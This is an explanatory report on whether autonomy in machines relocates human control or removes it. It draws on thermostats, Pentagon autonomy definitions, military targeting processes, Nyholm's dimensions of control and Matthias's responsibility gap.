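# Whether autonomy in machines is a different kind of control or the absence of control

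## What control and autonomy mean

An autonomous machine carries out a task without further human input once someone has switched it on. A robot vacuum cleaner cleans a room with nobody steering it, and a self-driving car takes its passenger across town while the passenger reads. A few weapons search for and attack targets that no person has individually chosen. In each case the machine acts alone, but people wrote its software, picked its task and decided where it may operate, so it is not obvious whether its autonomy is a form of human control or the lack of it.

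Some writers hold that the people who build a machine and set its limits still control it, but do so in advance and from a distance. Others hold that nobody controls a machine once nobody can steer it, however it was designed. A third group judges control by whether the machine's behaviour still responds to the reasons people have for using it.

Part of the disagreement is about words, because both "autonomy" and "control" are ambiguous. "Autonomous robot" can bring to mind anything from a Roomba to the Terminator. In May 2014, governments met under a UN weapons convention for their first joint talks on autonomous weapons. *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a strong sense of confusion at the meeting about what the subject was.

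### Three questions about control

Control is the ability to bring something into a chosen state and keep it there. Saying that a machine is "under human control" is therefore incomplete, because it matters who has that ability and over what. People tend to confuse three questions: whether people control the machine, meaning that someone can start it, stop it or change its behavior; whether people control the outcome, such as whether a pedestrian gets across the road or which ship sinks; and whether the machine itself controls anything.

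Having one kind of control does not guarantee having the others. In *A new control problem*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) repeats an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy about a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order. When a passenger tells it to stop on a highway, it stops at once and the traffic behind crashes into it. The passenger had full control over the car but very little over the consequences of stopping.

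Guided weapons show the opposite pattern. The security analysts Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that these weapons have given people more control over the use of force, because a military can now aim at one building, or one floor of it, where it once bombed whole cities. Many of these weapons cannot be recalled after launch, but the same is true of unguided projectiles, such as a stone from a sling. A homing device gives the attacker more control over the outcome without giving anyone more control over the projectile in flight.

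Engineers already describe some machines as controlling things themselves. Some military aircraft, for example, carry a system that will "take control" if a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. Whether the system literally takes control, or the phrase is shorthand for something the designers did, is a separate dispute.

### The control loop

A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that moves something towards a goal. A simple example is the household thermostat, which can be illustrated with a few made-up but realistic numbers.

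Suppose the occupant turns the dial to 20°C, which engineers call the set point. The sensor reads the air at 18°C. The thermostat subtracts the reading from the set point, which gives an error of 2 degrees, and switches the boiler on. The room warms to 19°C (error 1) and then 20°C (error 0). Reacting to every tiny error would switch the boiler on and off all day, so this thermostat keeps it on until the room reaches 20.5°C, then off until the room cools to 19.5°C, and the cycle repeats. The temperature is rarely exactly 20°C, but it stays within about half a degree of it.

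Suppose the house loses 200 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, and the boiler delivers 6,000 watts. On a night when it is 0°C outdoors, holding the house at 20°C takes 200 × 20 = 4,000 watts, so the boiler runs for about 40 minutes in each hour. If someone has left a window ajar and the loss rises to 250 watts per degree, the house needs 5,000 watts and the boiler runs for 50 minutes. The occupant is asleep and decides none of this. They could not have predicted when the boiler would fire without knowing about the window. They still control the temperature, because they got the 20°C they chose and would have got 17°C if they had chosen that. They do not control the boiler minute by minute, and they have no need to.

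The thermostat can hold the set temperature only if the boiler can supply enough heat. Suppose the window is shut again and the outdoor temperature falls to −15°C. Holding 20°C now takes 200 × 35 = 7,000 watts, but the boiler can supply only 6,000. It runs continuously, and the room settles at 15°C, where the house loses heat as fast as the boiler supplies it. Nothing has broken, and the occupant can still turn the dial or switch the boiler off, so they still control the machine even though they have lost control of the temperature.

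By the definition above, the thermostat also has some claim to control the room's temperature, since it brings the room to 20°C and keeps it there. But a person chose that temperature, which complicates the claim.

### Two senses of autonomy

In moral philosophy, a person is autonomous when they act on thoughts and motives that are really their own and can control their behaviour. In computer science, autonomy usually means that a robot or program can do complex tasks by itself, in unpredictable surroundings, for long periods. The 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) warns that these are different ideas. This report calls the first moral autonomy, the capacity to choose and endorse one's own ends or principles, and the second operational autonomy, a machine's capacity to carry out a task without further human input.

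Operational autonomy, the ability to act unaided, has little to do with moral autonomy, which is being a moral agent with ends of one's own. A robot vacuum cleaner has operational autonomy but no moral autonomy, while a prisoner in a locked cell can do almost nothing unaided but is still a moral agent.

Confusion about what control and autonomy mean causes problems mainly when people assign blame. On most philosophical accounts, a person is responsible for a harm only if they had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and were free to act otherwise. Calling a machine "autonomous" makes it easy to assume that the machine made the choice, and therefore that its makers and users did not. A "responsibility gap" is a harm by a machine for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Worries about such gaps do not depend on assuming that the machine chose,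 but that assumption makes them sound more obvious than they are.

Operational autonomy is also loosely defined. Scharre and Horowitz say that in its simplest form it is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input, a definition that includes a thermostat. Other writers reserve the word for more sophisticated devices. Scharre and Horowitz describe a rough scale on which a mechanical thermostat is "automatic", a programmable one is "automated", and one that learns the household's habits is "autonomous", but they add that the boundaries between these grades are unclear. All three can regulate the temperature while the occupant sleeps.

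### Two American definitions

Much of the debate about weapons starts from definitions written by the US military and its advisers. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, defines autonomy as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", "self-governing". The board chose this wording for a purpose, since the Pentagon had asked it to find ways of using autonomy more aggressively. It complained that the word "autonomy" made some military leaders picture computers taking "uncontrolled action", and replied that human operators supervise every autonomous system "at some level" and that the software embodies the limits its designers set.

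"At some level" is a broad phrase in that reply, since an officer who supervises a mission does not thereby supervise each weapon in flight, and for some weapons no one can. The limits are part of the definition. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) also builds limits into its definition, treating autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity that may act within specific boundaries. On this usage, a system with no limits would not count as autonomous. That is a decision about vocabulary, and it leaves open how much control the limits give anyone.

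The other definition has more practical force because it determines which weapons need special approval. It comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version had read "human operator" and that "human" had been removed. The change probably matters less than it seems to, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

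The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the American test depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. A modern homing missile counts as "semi-autonomous", however advanced its electronics, if an operator picked the aircraft it is chasing. The operator may also pick a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. But picking a type, such as every tank of a certain model, does not count as selecting a target, so a weapon with that instruction is autonomous however simple its sensor. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence added a requirement that the American test lacks, that a system understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* interprets this standard as coming close to general artificial intelligence.

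This makes the American category wide. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2025) defends the "once activated" approach, calls it the predominant view, and accepts that it covers mundane equipment that has existed for decades. Scharre and Horowitz think a definition that captures large numbers of existing weapons is almost certainly wrong, because people are worried about future weapons. The directive deals with the problem by varying the approval requirements. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A supervised system that defends a crewed ship or a base against a sudden missile attack is exempt, although it still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

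On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so its wording may change. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the underlying problem is a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the term to the software that assigns targets to drones, on the grounds that the decision to strike is increasingly made there rather than in the drone.

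### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand describes a person's position relative to a machine's control loop. With a human in the loop, the machine does part of the job, then waits for a person before it goes on. With a human on the loop, the machine does the whole job while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the machine does the whole job and nobody can step in. For weapons, Scharre and Horowitz apply the shorthand to one function, selecting and attacking specific targets.

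Whether a person is on the loop or out of it is a property of their relationship to the device, not of the device itself. Someone sitting in the living room is on the loop of their thermostat because they can feel the room overheating and turn the dial down. When they leave for work, they are out of the loop, even though the thermostat has not changed.

A person can also be in the loop for one function and out of it for another. For example, a pilot may fire at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. A computer identifies the possible target from radar data, and the pilot never gets a picture of it. The pilot weighs its height, speed and identification signals, decides to attack, and launches a missile that may be impossible to call back. The pilot is in the loop for choosing the target, but nobody is in the loop for steering the missile. Similarly, a self-driving car may handle every turn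 while its passenger still chooses the destination. This is why Scharre and Horowitz regard it as meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. They compare a landmine with a toaster. Both are simple mechanical switches with humans out of the loop once activated, but only the landmine raises an ethical question.

The Defense Science Board had a similar complaint about the many official scales of "levels of autonomy" and recommended dropping them. It argued that a system can operate at several levels at once, one for each function, and that the scales focus attention on the computer when designers should be deciding how to divide the work between computer and operator.

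### Nyholm's account of control

Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop is a coarse measure of control, because it does not distinguish a supervisor who understands the machine from one who only has a stop button. Nyholm offers a finer measure, drawn from several areas of philosophy.

On his account, control can be more or less direct. A driver controls a car's direction fairly directly by turning the wheel, while someone with a willing chauffeur controls it indirectly by asking. Some things allow only indirect control. People cannot will themselves into a good mood, for example, but they may know that jazz or a run in the forest tends to put them in one. Control can also be more or less robust, depending on how wide a range of circumstances it holds in. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in rain and when tired, while a poor one may keep it only on a dry road after a good night's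 sleep. The thermostat on the −15°C night is a failure of robustness, because the occupant did control the indoor temperature, but only down to a certain outdoor temperature.

Nyholm then lists five dimensions along which someone can have more or less control over a thing:

1. whether it aligns with their values, wishes or instructions
2. whether, and in how much detail, they understand it
3. whether they can monitor it
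4. whether they can intervene, and how precisely, how often and how easily
5. whether they can change, update or stop it

Nyholm leaves the list open to additions. A person who has all five in full, across a very wide range of circumstances, has as much control as anyone can have. More often, several people hold different parts. For example, an engineer may understand the system, while an operator watches it and a manager has the authority to withdraw it. Nyholm notes that many people may then have a little control while no one has much, and that they may not belong to an organisation that has clearly divided the responsibilities.

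Legislators have separately arrived at a similar list. Directive 3000.09 requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to define it in a draft finished in June 2026. Systems would have to allow supervision, include some means of intervening or terminating, give controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how the systems selected targets. Campaigners for "meaningful human control" over weapons are debating much the same issues.

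### Three machines

Nyholm does not score particular machines on his five dimensions. Doing so takes some judgement, and the ratings below are for typical designs.

| Dimension | Ship's defensive gun (its crew) | Searching munition (whoever launches it) | Self-driving car (its safety driver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with wishes | High | Partial | High for the destination, partial for the driving |
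| Understanding | High | High for the rule, low for the actual target | Low |
| Monitoring | High | None | High while the driver watches |
| Intervention | Partial, often too late for the first shot | None after launch | High if the driver reacts in time |
| Power to change or stop | High | None after launch | Can stop it, cannot change it |

The gun protects a ship against incoming missiles. At least 30 countries have or are developing human-supervised defences of this kind, on ships, land bases or vehicles, because an attack can arrive faster than a person could approve each shot. The crew switch the system on, and it fires at whatever meets criteria people wrote beforehand. They can see what it is engaging and halt it. Their ability to intervene is the weak point in their control, because the gun is there to act faster than people can. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew may be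 too slow to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can prevent the next one. The crew are also on board, so they can override the gun physically if the software fails.

The munition is harder to classify. Its operator launches it towards an area where it flies a search pattern, possibly for hours, looking for a class of target such as enemy radars. When it finds one, it dives into it. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find only one such weapon in service, the Israeli Harpy. CSIS has since described Russia's V2U drone as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy on board a drone. The person who launches a Harpy-type weapon understands the rule it follows but does not know which radar it will hit, or what will be next to that radar when it does. Any control they have over the outcome comes from choosing the area, the class of target and the length of the search before launch. American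 policy requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or seek more input from an operator, though a munition with no radio link can only break off.

The self-driving car is experimental and has a safety driver, whose job is to take over when the software makes a mistake. Nominally, the driver has more control than the person who launched the munition, and can intervene more directly than the gun's crew, with a view of the road, a steering wheel and a brake. But the driver understands little of how the software reaches its decisions, and only the company can alter it, so two of Nyholm's dimensions of control belong partly or wholly to others. The remaining dimensions depend on the driver noticing a problem and acting within a few seconds, possibly after hours in which nothing went wrong. In 2018 a car of this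 kind, with a safety driver inside, struck and killed a pedestrian, the first such death. Nyholm judges that the driver seems not to have had enough control over the car to prevent the accident.

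## The view that autonomy moves human control elsewhere

The safety driver in an experimental self-driving car can brake just before a crash, but only the company can change the software, and it has to do so well beforehand. Some writers think this division is typical of autonomous machines. When a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it lose some control and other people gain it, usually exercising it earlier and from another place. On this view, when a machine acts alone, human control has changed hands rather than disappeared.

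The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People set an autonomous machine's goals, design it, and decide where and when it operates.
2. Those choices shape what the machine does.
3. Shaping a machine's behaviour in this way is a form of control over it.
4. So an autonomous machine remains under human control.

In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (Technology and Society, 2017), Deborah Johnson, an ethicist, and Merel Noorman, who studies responsibility for computer systems, support the first premise with the example of an autonomous car. Engineers design the car, watch it during development and adjust it. People decide when it is ready for road tests and when it is safe enough to sell. Once on the road, it still depends on traffic lights, petrol pumps and other drivers obeying the law. Johnson and Noorman call the whole arrangement a sociotechnical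 system, meaning a set of devices and social practices that together carry out a task.

The second premise distinguishes machines from natural hazards. A river in flood and a cleaning robot both obey the laws of physics. But a full explanation of the robot's route, unlike one of the river's course, has to mention what its designers wanted. In this sense the makers have inscribed their intentions in the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Noorman also wrote, gives the example of software that hides unsuitable posts from internet users. The software's behaviour reflects what its developers, their managers and their clients think people ought to see. The inscription is never complete, because people often use a technology in ways its designers did not foresee.

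Premise 3 is much easier to dispute, because shaping something can fall well short of controlling it. A builder who skimps on foundations shapes how a house will crack, but cannot choose where the cracks appear. For shaping to count as control, someone has to be able to choose what the machine does and get that result. How far choices made in advance can achieve this is a separate question, but in simple cases they clearly can. An occupant who sets the thermostat once gets the chosen temperature on all but the coldest nights. The manufacturer also has a little control, since it chose how far the temperature may drift from the setting.

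### Opening the black box

People who discuss military robots often treat autonomy as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs. Johnson and Noorman want them to examine how it works. Computer scientists, they point out, use "autonomy" to mean several things. Some mean a high level of automation, others mean that a machine navigates using an internal model of its surroundings, and others mean just that it responds to its sensors, but none of these amounts to moral autonomy.

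Their main example is a drone that people call autonomous because it can take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it unaided, which is a very different ability from choosing targets in combat. Even the flying may be less independent than it sounds. If the drone navigates by itself only under "normal conditions", an operator may still have to monitor it when conditions are abnormal, so she needs to know and understand what it is doing throughout. This raises fairly ordinary questions about responsibility, such as whether anyone told the operator to keep watch, whether her display showed enough, and who decided which conditions counted as normal. An investigator can put these questions to particular people, and they are easier to answer than the question of who is to blame for a robot's own decision.

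Johnson and Noorman's overarching principle is that human beings are responsible for the behaviour of artificial agents, their term for robots and programs that perform tasks on people's behalf. They do not claim that human beings will always control these agents, and they accept that people may be unable to control a learning machine directly or predict fully what it will do in a given situation. But they argue that if such a machine is ever in use, somebody will have decided to release it in that condition.

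Johnson (2014) states in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that people can lose control of machines. Engineers can design a machine so that nobody understands or controls it, so that people control it well, or so that people control only some aspects of its behaviour. She also distinguishes the decision to put an uncontrollable machine into service from the decision to accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. A society could make the first decision without the second. Strict liability, for example, already makes people pay for some harms whether or not they could have prevented them. Johnson also sees a practical reason to keep people responsible, because doing so puts pressure on developers to make their machines safe.

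This argument supports human responsibility better than it supports human control. If people can be responsible for things they do not control, then finding someone responsible for a machine does not show that anyone controls it. A person who unties a boat in a fast current is to blame for where it ends up, even though they cannot steer it. Johnson and Noorman therefore support the first two premises well, but on their account the conclusion holds only for machines that people have chosen to keep controllable.

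That choice tends to come early. When Google began testing its cars on public streets, a debate started about whether existing liability law in California and Nevada covered them. By then, as Technology and Society recounts, the company had already made many decisions about how the car should behave. Early design decisions can rule out some ways of assigning responsibility later. For instance, investigators can reconstruct an accident from a vehicle's data only if the designers built in a way to record it.

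Johnson adds that no law of nature pushes technology towards machines that nobody understands. Researchers, funders, regulators, manufacturers, journalists and the public all influence what gets built, and they want different things. In *Responsibility practices and unmanned military technologies* (2013), Noorman similarly describes responsibility for military robots as the outcome of continuing negotiations between the people involved. This is plausible as history, but influence over a negotiation is a weak form of control, and an ordinary car buyer or foot soldier has very little of it.

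### The ideal of direct control

In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argue that people need not, in principle, fear a machine merely because nobody is steering it directly and consciously. They criticize the assumption that real control is direct and conscious, like that of a driver who turns the wheel while thinking about the road. Some of the unease about autonomous machines rests on this assumption.

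Ordinary skills suggest that this view is right. A good pianist controls the music without consciously choosing each finger movement, and would probably play worse if she tried to choose them. Control doesn't have to be direct either, as Nyholm's example of the willing chauffeur shows. If people lacked control whenever they weren't steering consciously or directly, they would control very little of what they do.

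The words "in principle" matter because a particular delegation can still be reckless. Delegation means giving a task to another agent or a machine while keeping some say over its goal or limits. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio conclude that anyone who wants to state the risks of automation has to work out how much people can sustainably delegate to robots, which they call a difficult task. A critic therefore has to show more than that no person is directly operating the machine. But the examples of the pianist and the chauffeur also settle little about weapons. The pianist hears every note and can stop at any bar, and the passenger can tell the chauffeur to turn round, but someone who has launched a searching munition with no radio link can do nothing comparable.

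In *The Control Paradox*, Di Nucci (2020) names a related puzzle. People often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that it is taking control away from them. He regards the fear as understandable.

Cruise control shows how the hope and the fear can both be reasonable. A driver who sets it to 100 km/h may hold a steadier speed over hills than they would using the pedal. They have given up moment-to-moment control of the engine and gained control of the speed. On a patch of ice, they may want control of the engine back, and how quickly they can get it matters a great deal. Specifying what the driver controls resolves much of the paradox, but the fear is still justified wherever a person gives up a means of control and cannot recover it in time. People also automate tasks to save money or effort, and in those cases they may lose some control without gaining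 any elsewhere.

### Officials and system designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described control moving in this way inside government. Street-level officials deal with the public and decide individual cases, usually with some discretion in how they apply the rules. Bovens and Zouridis studied student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands and found that as computers took over the decisions, this discretion moved to the people who designed the systems.

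Suppose 50 officials each decide 2,000 student grant applications a year, or 100,000 in all. A student qualifies if their parents earned less than €40,000 in the last tax year. One applicant's father lost his job in March, after that year ended. An official who reads the covering letter may be able to use the family's new, lower income instead.

Now suppose a program replaces the officials and takes each family's income straight from last year's tax records. If 2% of the families have fallen below the threshold since then, the design team has turned down 2,000 students by choosing which year to use. The team made that choice in one line of code, without meeting any of the students and perhaps two years before they applied.

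The ministry now has more control over the general pattern of grants. It could never get 50 officials to read a rule in exactly the same way, but now two families with the same tax record get the same answer. It can also change all 100,000 decisions by changing that one line. However, it has less control over unusual cases, and so does everyone else, unless there is an appeal that ends with a person who can overrule the program. The officials also had the applicants in front of them, while the designers of such systems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rarely see how their decisions affect individuals.

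### Decisions made before a weapon is released

The most detailed support for this view comes from research on military targeting. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that people debating autonomous weapons focus on the moment of attack and overlook most of the decisions that lead up to it. Her research, commissioned by the Dutch defence and foreign ministries, draws on doctrine, training courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty military practitioners.

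In a NATO operation, representatives of the member states first decide that military intervention is necessary. They set its overall aims and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. Six phases follow, which can overlap or loop back:

1. The commander of the joint force turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks.
2. Staff develop the targets. They study how the enemy's systems fit together, check the intelligence, check each target against the law and the commander's objectives, and rank the results. The commander then approves, rejects or suspends each target at a board that includes legal and political advisers.
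3. Specialists match each target with a suitable weapon or non-lethal method, and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to particular forces.
5. Those forces plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed back into the first phase.

Nobody releases a weapon until the fifth phase. Ekelhof's example of an oil refinery shows how much people may have decided by then. A strike on the wrong part of the plant could start a fire that endangers the population and permanently ruins the refinery. Planners may therefore prefer to disable it by non-lethal means, which requires experts in both refineries and non-lethal methods. Studying a whole system of targets like this can take many months. The choices that most affect who gets hurt may therefore be made long before anyone takes off.

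Ekelhof also thinks that some of the most influential autonomous technology in targeting carries no weapon. Some practitioners estimate that intelligence work makes up 85 to 90 percent of targeting. When she was writing, analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the video that drones collected, and spent about 80 percent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. The Pentagon had set up Project Maven to automate some of this work. Software that chooses which images an analyst sees, or labels their contents as "weapon" or "combatant", affects which targets reach the commander's list. A person still approves every strike, and the software doesn't meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but some of the control over what gets struck has moved to whoever chose the labels.

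Ekelhof writes that better information could increase human control, but that careless use of the same software could cause an unacceptable loss of it. Her own evidence suggests three limits on how reassuring the six phases are.

Ekelhof leaves defensive systems, such as a ship's defensive gun, out of her analysis because self-defence involves no elaborate targeting process, so little of her analysis applies to them.

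A targeting decision can also become outdated. Ekelhof notes that insurgents may use a hospital as a command centre, but a week later the centre may have moved and local people may have begun to return. A pilot who sees the people can hold fire, but a weapon that cannot recognise the change or receive new orders will carry out the original decision.

The process also becomes less thorough under pressure. NATO members found in the Balkans, Libya and the campaign against Islamic State that they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. Forces in that position mostly react to events and plan each strike much less. Ekelhof suspects that in a major war, states might abandon their restrictions on autonomous systems if their enemies took more risks.

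How much the earlier decisions determine also depends on the weapon. They largely fix the outcome when a guided bomb is aimed at a particular bridge, but only the area and the kind of target when the weapon is a munition that searches for targets. Ekelhof shows convincingly that people make many important decisions before an attack, but it does not follow that those decisions control the attack.

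### Control by whom

A machine can be under "human control" in the sense that some human controls it, even if the people who use it or suffer from it have no control over it. Johnson remarks in a footnote that some people cannot control many existing technologies that others can. She does not pursue the point, but it is a serious problem for anyone reassured by the argument.

Judges in several American states use risk scores when they decide on sentences and parole. In 2016 a civil society organisation analysed one algorithm's scores for 7,000 defendants and reported that they predicted reoffending poorly and seemed racially biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the judges did not fully understand how the program arrived at its scores, partly because the method was a trade secret. Judges still decided the sentences and could ignore the scores, but a private company had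 chosen which facts about a defendant would count towards the score, and how much. Some control over sentencing had therefore moved from public officials to people whom defendants could not question.

Someone who thinks control has moved can accept all this, because they never said it would move to the right person. A critic can at least use their account to work out where to look for it. Johnson and Noorman similarly complain that talk of machines deciding for themselves makes the people involved invisible. The reply seems fair, since the objection does not show that control has disappeared, but the objection does remove most of the reassurance. It does not help a pedestrian in front of a driverless car that an engineer in another city could have set a lower top speed.

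Transferring control can also be an improvement. A passenger may be better off if a careful company controls the car's braking than if a drunk friend does. Whether a transfer is acceptable depends on what the new holder knows, what they want and whom they answer to, and we can't infer any of these from the fact that they are human.

### Control in many hands

Control may also be spread so thinly that nobody has much of it, as Nyholm warned. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say who was responsible for what, a related difficulty that philosophers call the problem of many hands.

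The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Over two years in the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because one person's mistake might not have been fatal without the other mistakes. Investigators of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 likewise found design faults, human errors, insufficient training and problems in organisational culture.

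Johnson has a good answer for cases where particular people did have control but are hard to identify. Investigators can ask whether the design was adequate, the parts met their specifications, the instructions were clear and the users followed them. Each group then answers for its own contribution. The work may be slow, but nothing about the technology makes it impossible.

Human control is harder to locate when everyone did their part reasonably well. Imagine that a company tests a delivery robot on dry pavements and says so in the manual. The city approves the robot for pavements in general, since they are usually dry. A café puts out tables along its route, with a permit. One wet morning the robot skids into a customer. Any of the three could have prevented the accident, but none knew enough about what the others were doing to see it coming. Dividing up the blame afterwards would not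 show that any of them had controlled where the robot went that morning.

Ekelhof sees a similar risk in targeting, where people and machines form a long chain and a decision at one link limits what later links can do. Spreading decisions along the chain gives people more chances to catch a mistake. But it could also shift responsibility towards senior officers or software developers, or leave nobody accountable if armed forces adopt the technology without thinking through its effects.

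Many participants can still exercise control together. An airline or an army can control things that none of its members could control alone. This requires a working control loop, in which someone sees the results, compares them with what the organisation wanted and can change the parts that went wrong. NATO's sixth phase is meant to do this, but does it imperfectly. After an air strike, for example, finding out how many civilians were hurt may require an inspection on the ground. With the Therac-25, the loop was broken because the follow-up to accident reports was inadequate. The designers of the imaginary grants program would have a similar problem if nobody told them about the students it turned down.

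The computer scientists Mamdani and Pitt, whom Johnson and Noorman quote with approval, propose that every artificial agent have an owner, an identifiable person who takes responsibility for everything the agent does on their behalf without having to approve each action. This would settle who is responsible when something goes wrong and give owners a reason to be careful. But an owner who does not learn what the agent is doing in time to change it would be blamed for actions they could not control.

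## The view that autonomy removes human control

Some writers think that people do not control a machine while it acts autonomously. They compare anyone who uses such a machine to an owner who finds out too late what it is doing. They accept that people designed the machine and chose its task, but they do not count these earlier decisions as control, because they think a person has to exercise control while the machine is acting.

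This view has some support, because keeping a thing in a chosen state usually takes constant correction. A pilot notices each gust of wind and adjusts for it. If a machine does all of this and nobody can interrupt it, no person is making the corrections. The argument is incomplete, though, because a thermostat keeps a room at the temperature its owner chose even while the owner sleeps. Anyone who thinks autonomy removes control has to explain how other machines differ from a thermostat. They may interpret their instructions, learn, have their own goals, or act too fast for people to follow.

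### Autonomy as the absence of intervention

Gubrud (2015), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, defines a system as autonomous when it operates without further human intervention, a definition he calls "autonomy without mystery". He finds this meaning in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which he praises for avoiding arguments about free will, but he applies it more strictly than the Pentagon does. He counts a homing missile that finds its target after launch as autonomous, even if an operator picked the target beforehand, and writes that a missile that works as intended has simply not malfunctioned yet.

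His main example is the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous. Without contact with any person, it can avoid unexpected threats, search for an enemy fleet, pick out one ship and plan its final approach. The operator may have chosen that ship, but the missile can identify it only from radar and infrared signals, which bad weather or enemy countermeasures can degrade. The missile's software scores how well each signal matches a stored description, and the missile attacks if the score is high enough. Nobody can set the threshold at complete certainty, because the missile would then never attack. In effect, the operator chooses a description and the software determines which object fits it.

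This is a good reason to doubt that choosing a target in advance amounts to controlling what gets hit. But Gubrud's definition doesn't make autonomy the absence of control, because he counts a system as autonomous even if a person is watching and could override it. The crew of a ship's defensive gun can halt it, even if they never do. His proposals reflect the difference by allowing supervised defences against incoming munitions, within limits, and banning weapons like the anti-ship missile outright.

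Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, an essay on the website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, comes closer to defining autonomy as a lack of control. He distinguishes three ways in which people can govern a weapon:

- direction, which is how far people specify what it will do, from the first design to orders on the battlefield
- monitoring, which is how far they observe it
- control, which is how far they can intervene in real time to change what it is doing or shut it down

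The freer a weapon is of all three, the more autonomous it is. Scherer uses "control" more narrowly than usual, so "real-time intervention" is a clearer name for what Scherer means. A Predator drone has little autonomy, because it won't take off, select a target or fire without human input, and its crew watch it throughout. A missile also has little autonomy if people have fixed its target, timing and method of attack, even though nobody can intervene once it is flying. Scherer thinks the strongest concerns are about weapons that select targets without specific orders and without real-time supervision.

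This definition makes every fully autonomous weapon one that lacks human control, just as the Defense Science Board's definition makes every autonomous system a limited one. Under Scherer's scheme, no weapon can be completely autonomous, because designing a weapon counts as directing it and somebody designed every weapon. The dispute is over how much control people have through direction alone, when they can neither watch nor intervene. That depends on how closely the machine's later behaviour follows what they specified, and a machine that learns may depart far from it.

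### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias worked as a programmer before he turned to philosophy. His 2004 paper on learning machines introduced the term "responsibility gap". It was, in the words of the philosopher John Danaher, whom The Irish Times (2023) quotes, "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but researchers now debate it widely. The argument of Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows:

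1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it.
2. Having enough control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action in light of them.
3. The maker of a machine that goes on learning in use cannot predict what it will do in a given situation, and so cannot prevent it.
4. The machine's operator cannot do so either.
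5. So it is not fair to hold the maker or the operator responsible.

The first premise fits how people already assign blame. Matthias suggests that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling the operator what the device will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns their house down while using a candle normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write a full manual for a machine that changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory.

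Matthias describes programmers losing control gradually as their methods change. In a conventional program, they write every instruction and can find and fix each error. An expert system draws its own conclusions, but from rules that people can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, so people can find out what it has learned only by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can continue while the machine is in use, so its designers then have to permit errors.

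Matthias's best-known example is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias adds in a footnote that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

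The argument is weaker for a machine that stops learning before anyone uses it, because its makers can test the finished version, although tests cover only some of what it will do. Matthias also overstates how much unpredictability matters, as his own example of a lift shows.

Suppose the tower's lifts answer 10,000 calls a day, and the average wait under the old fixed program was 60 seconds. The learning program cuts it to 40 seconds, which saves passengers a total of about 55 hours of waiting a day. But one call in 100,000, or about one every ten days, now takes half an hour. The building manager got the shorter waits they wanted, though they can't predict where any lift will be at noon. The manager could also add a rule that sends the nearest lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the program has learned. That would prevent most of the long waits without anyone having to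 understand the learned behaviour.

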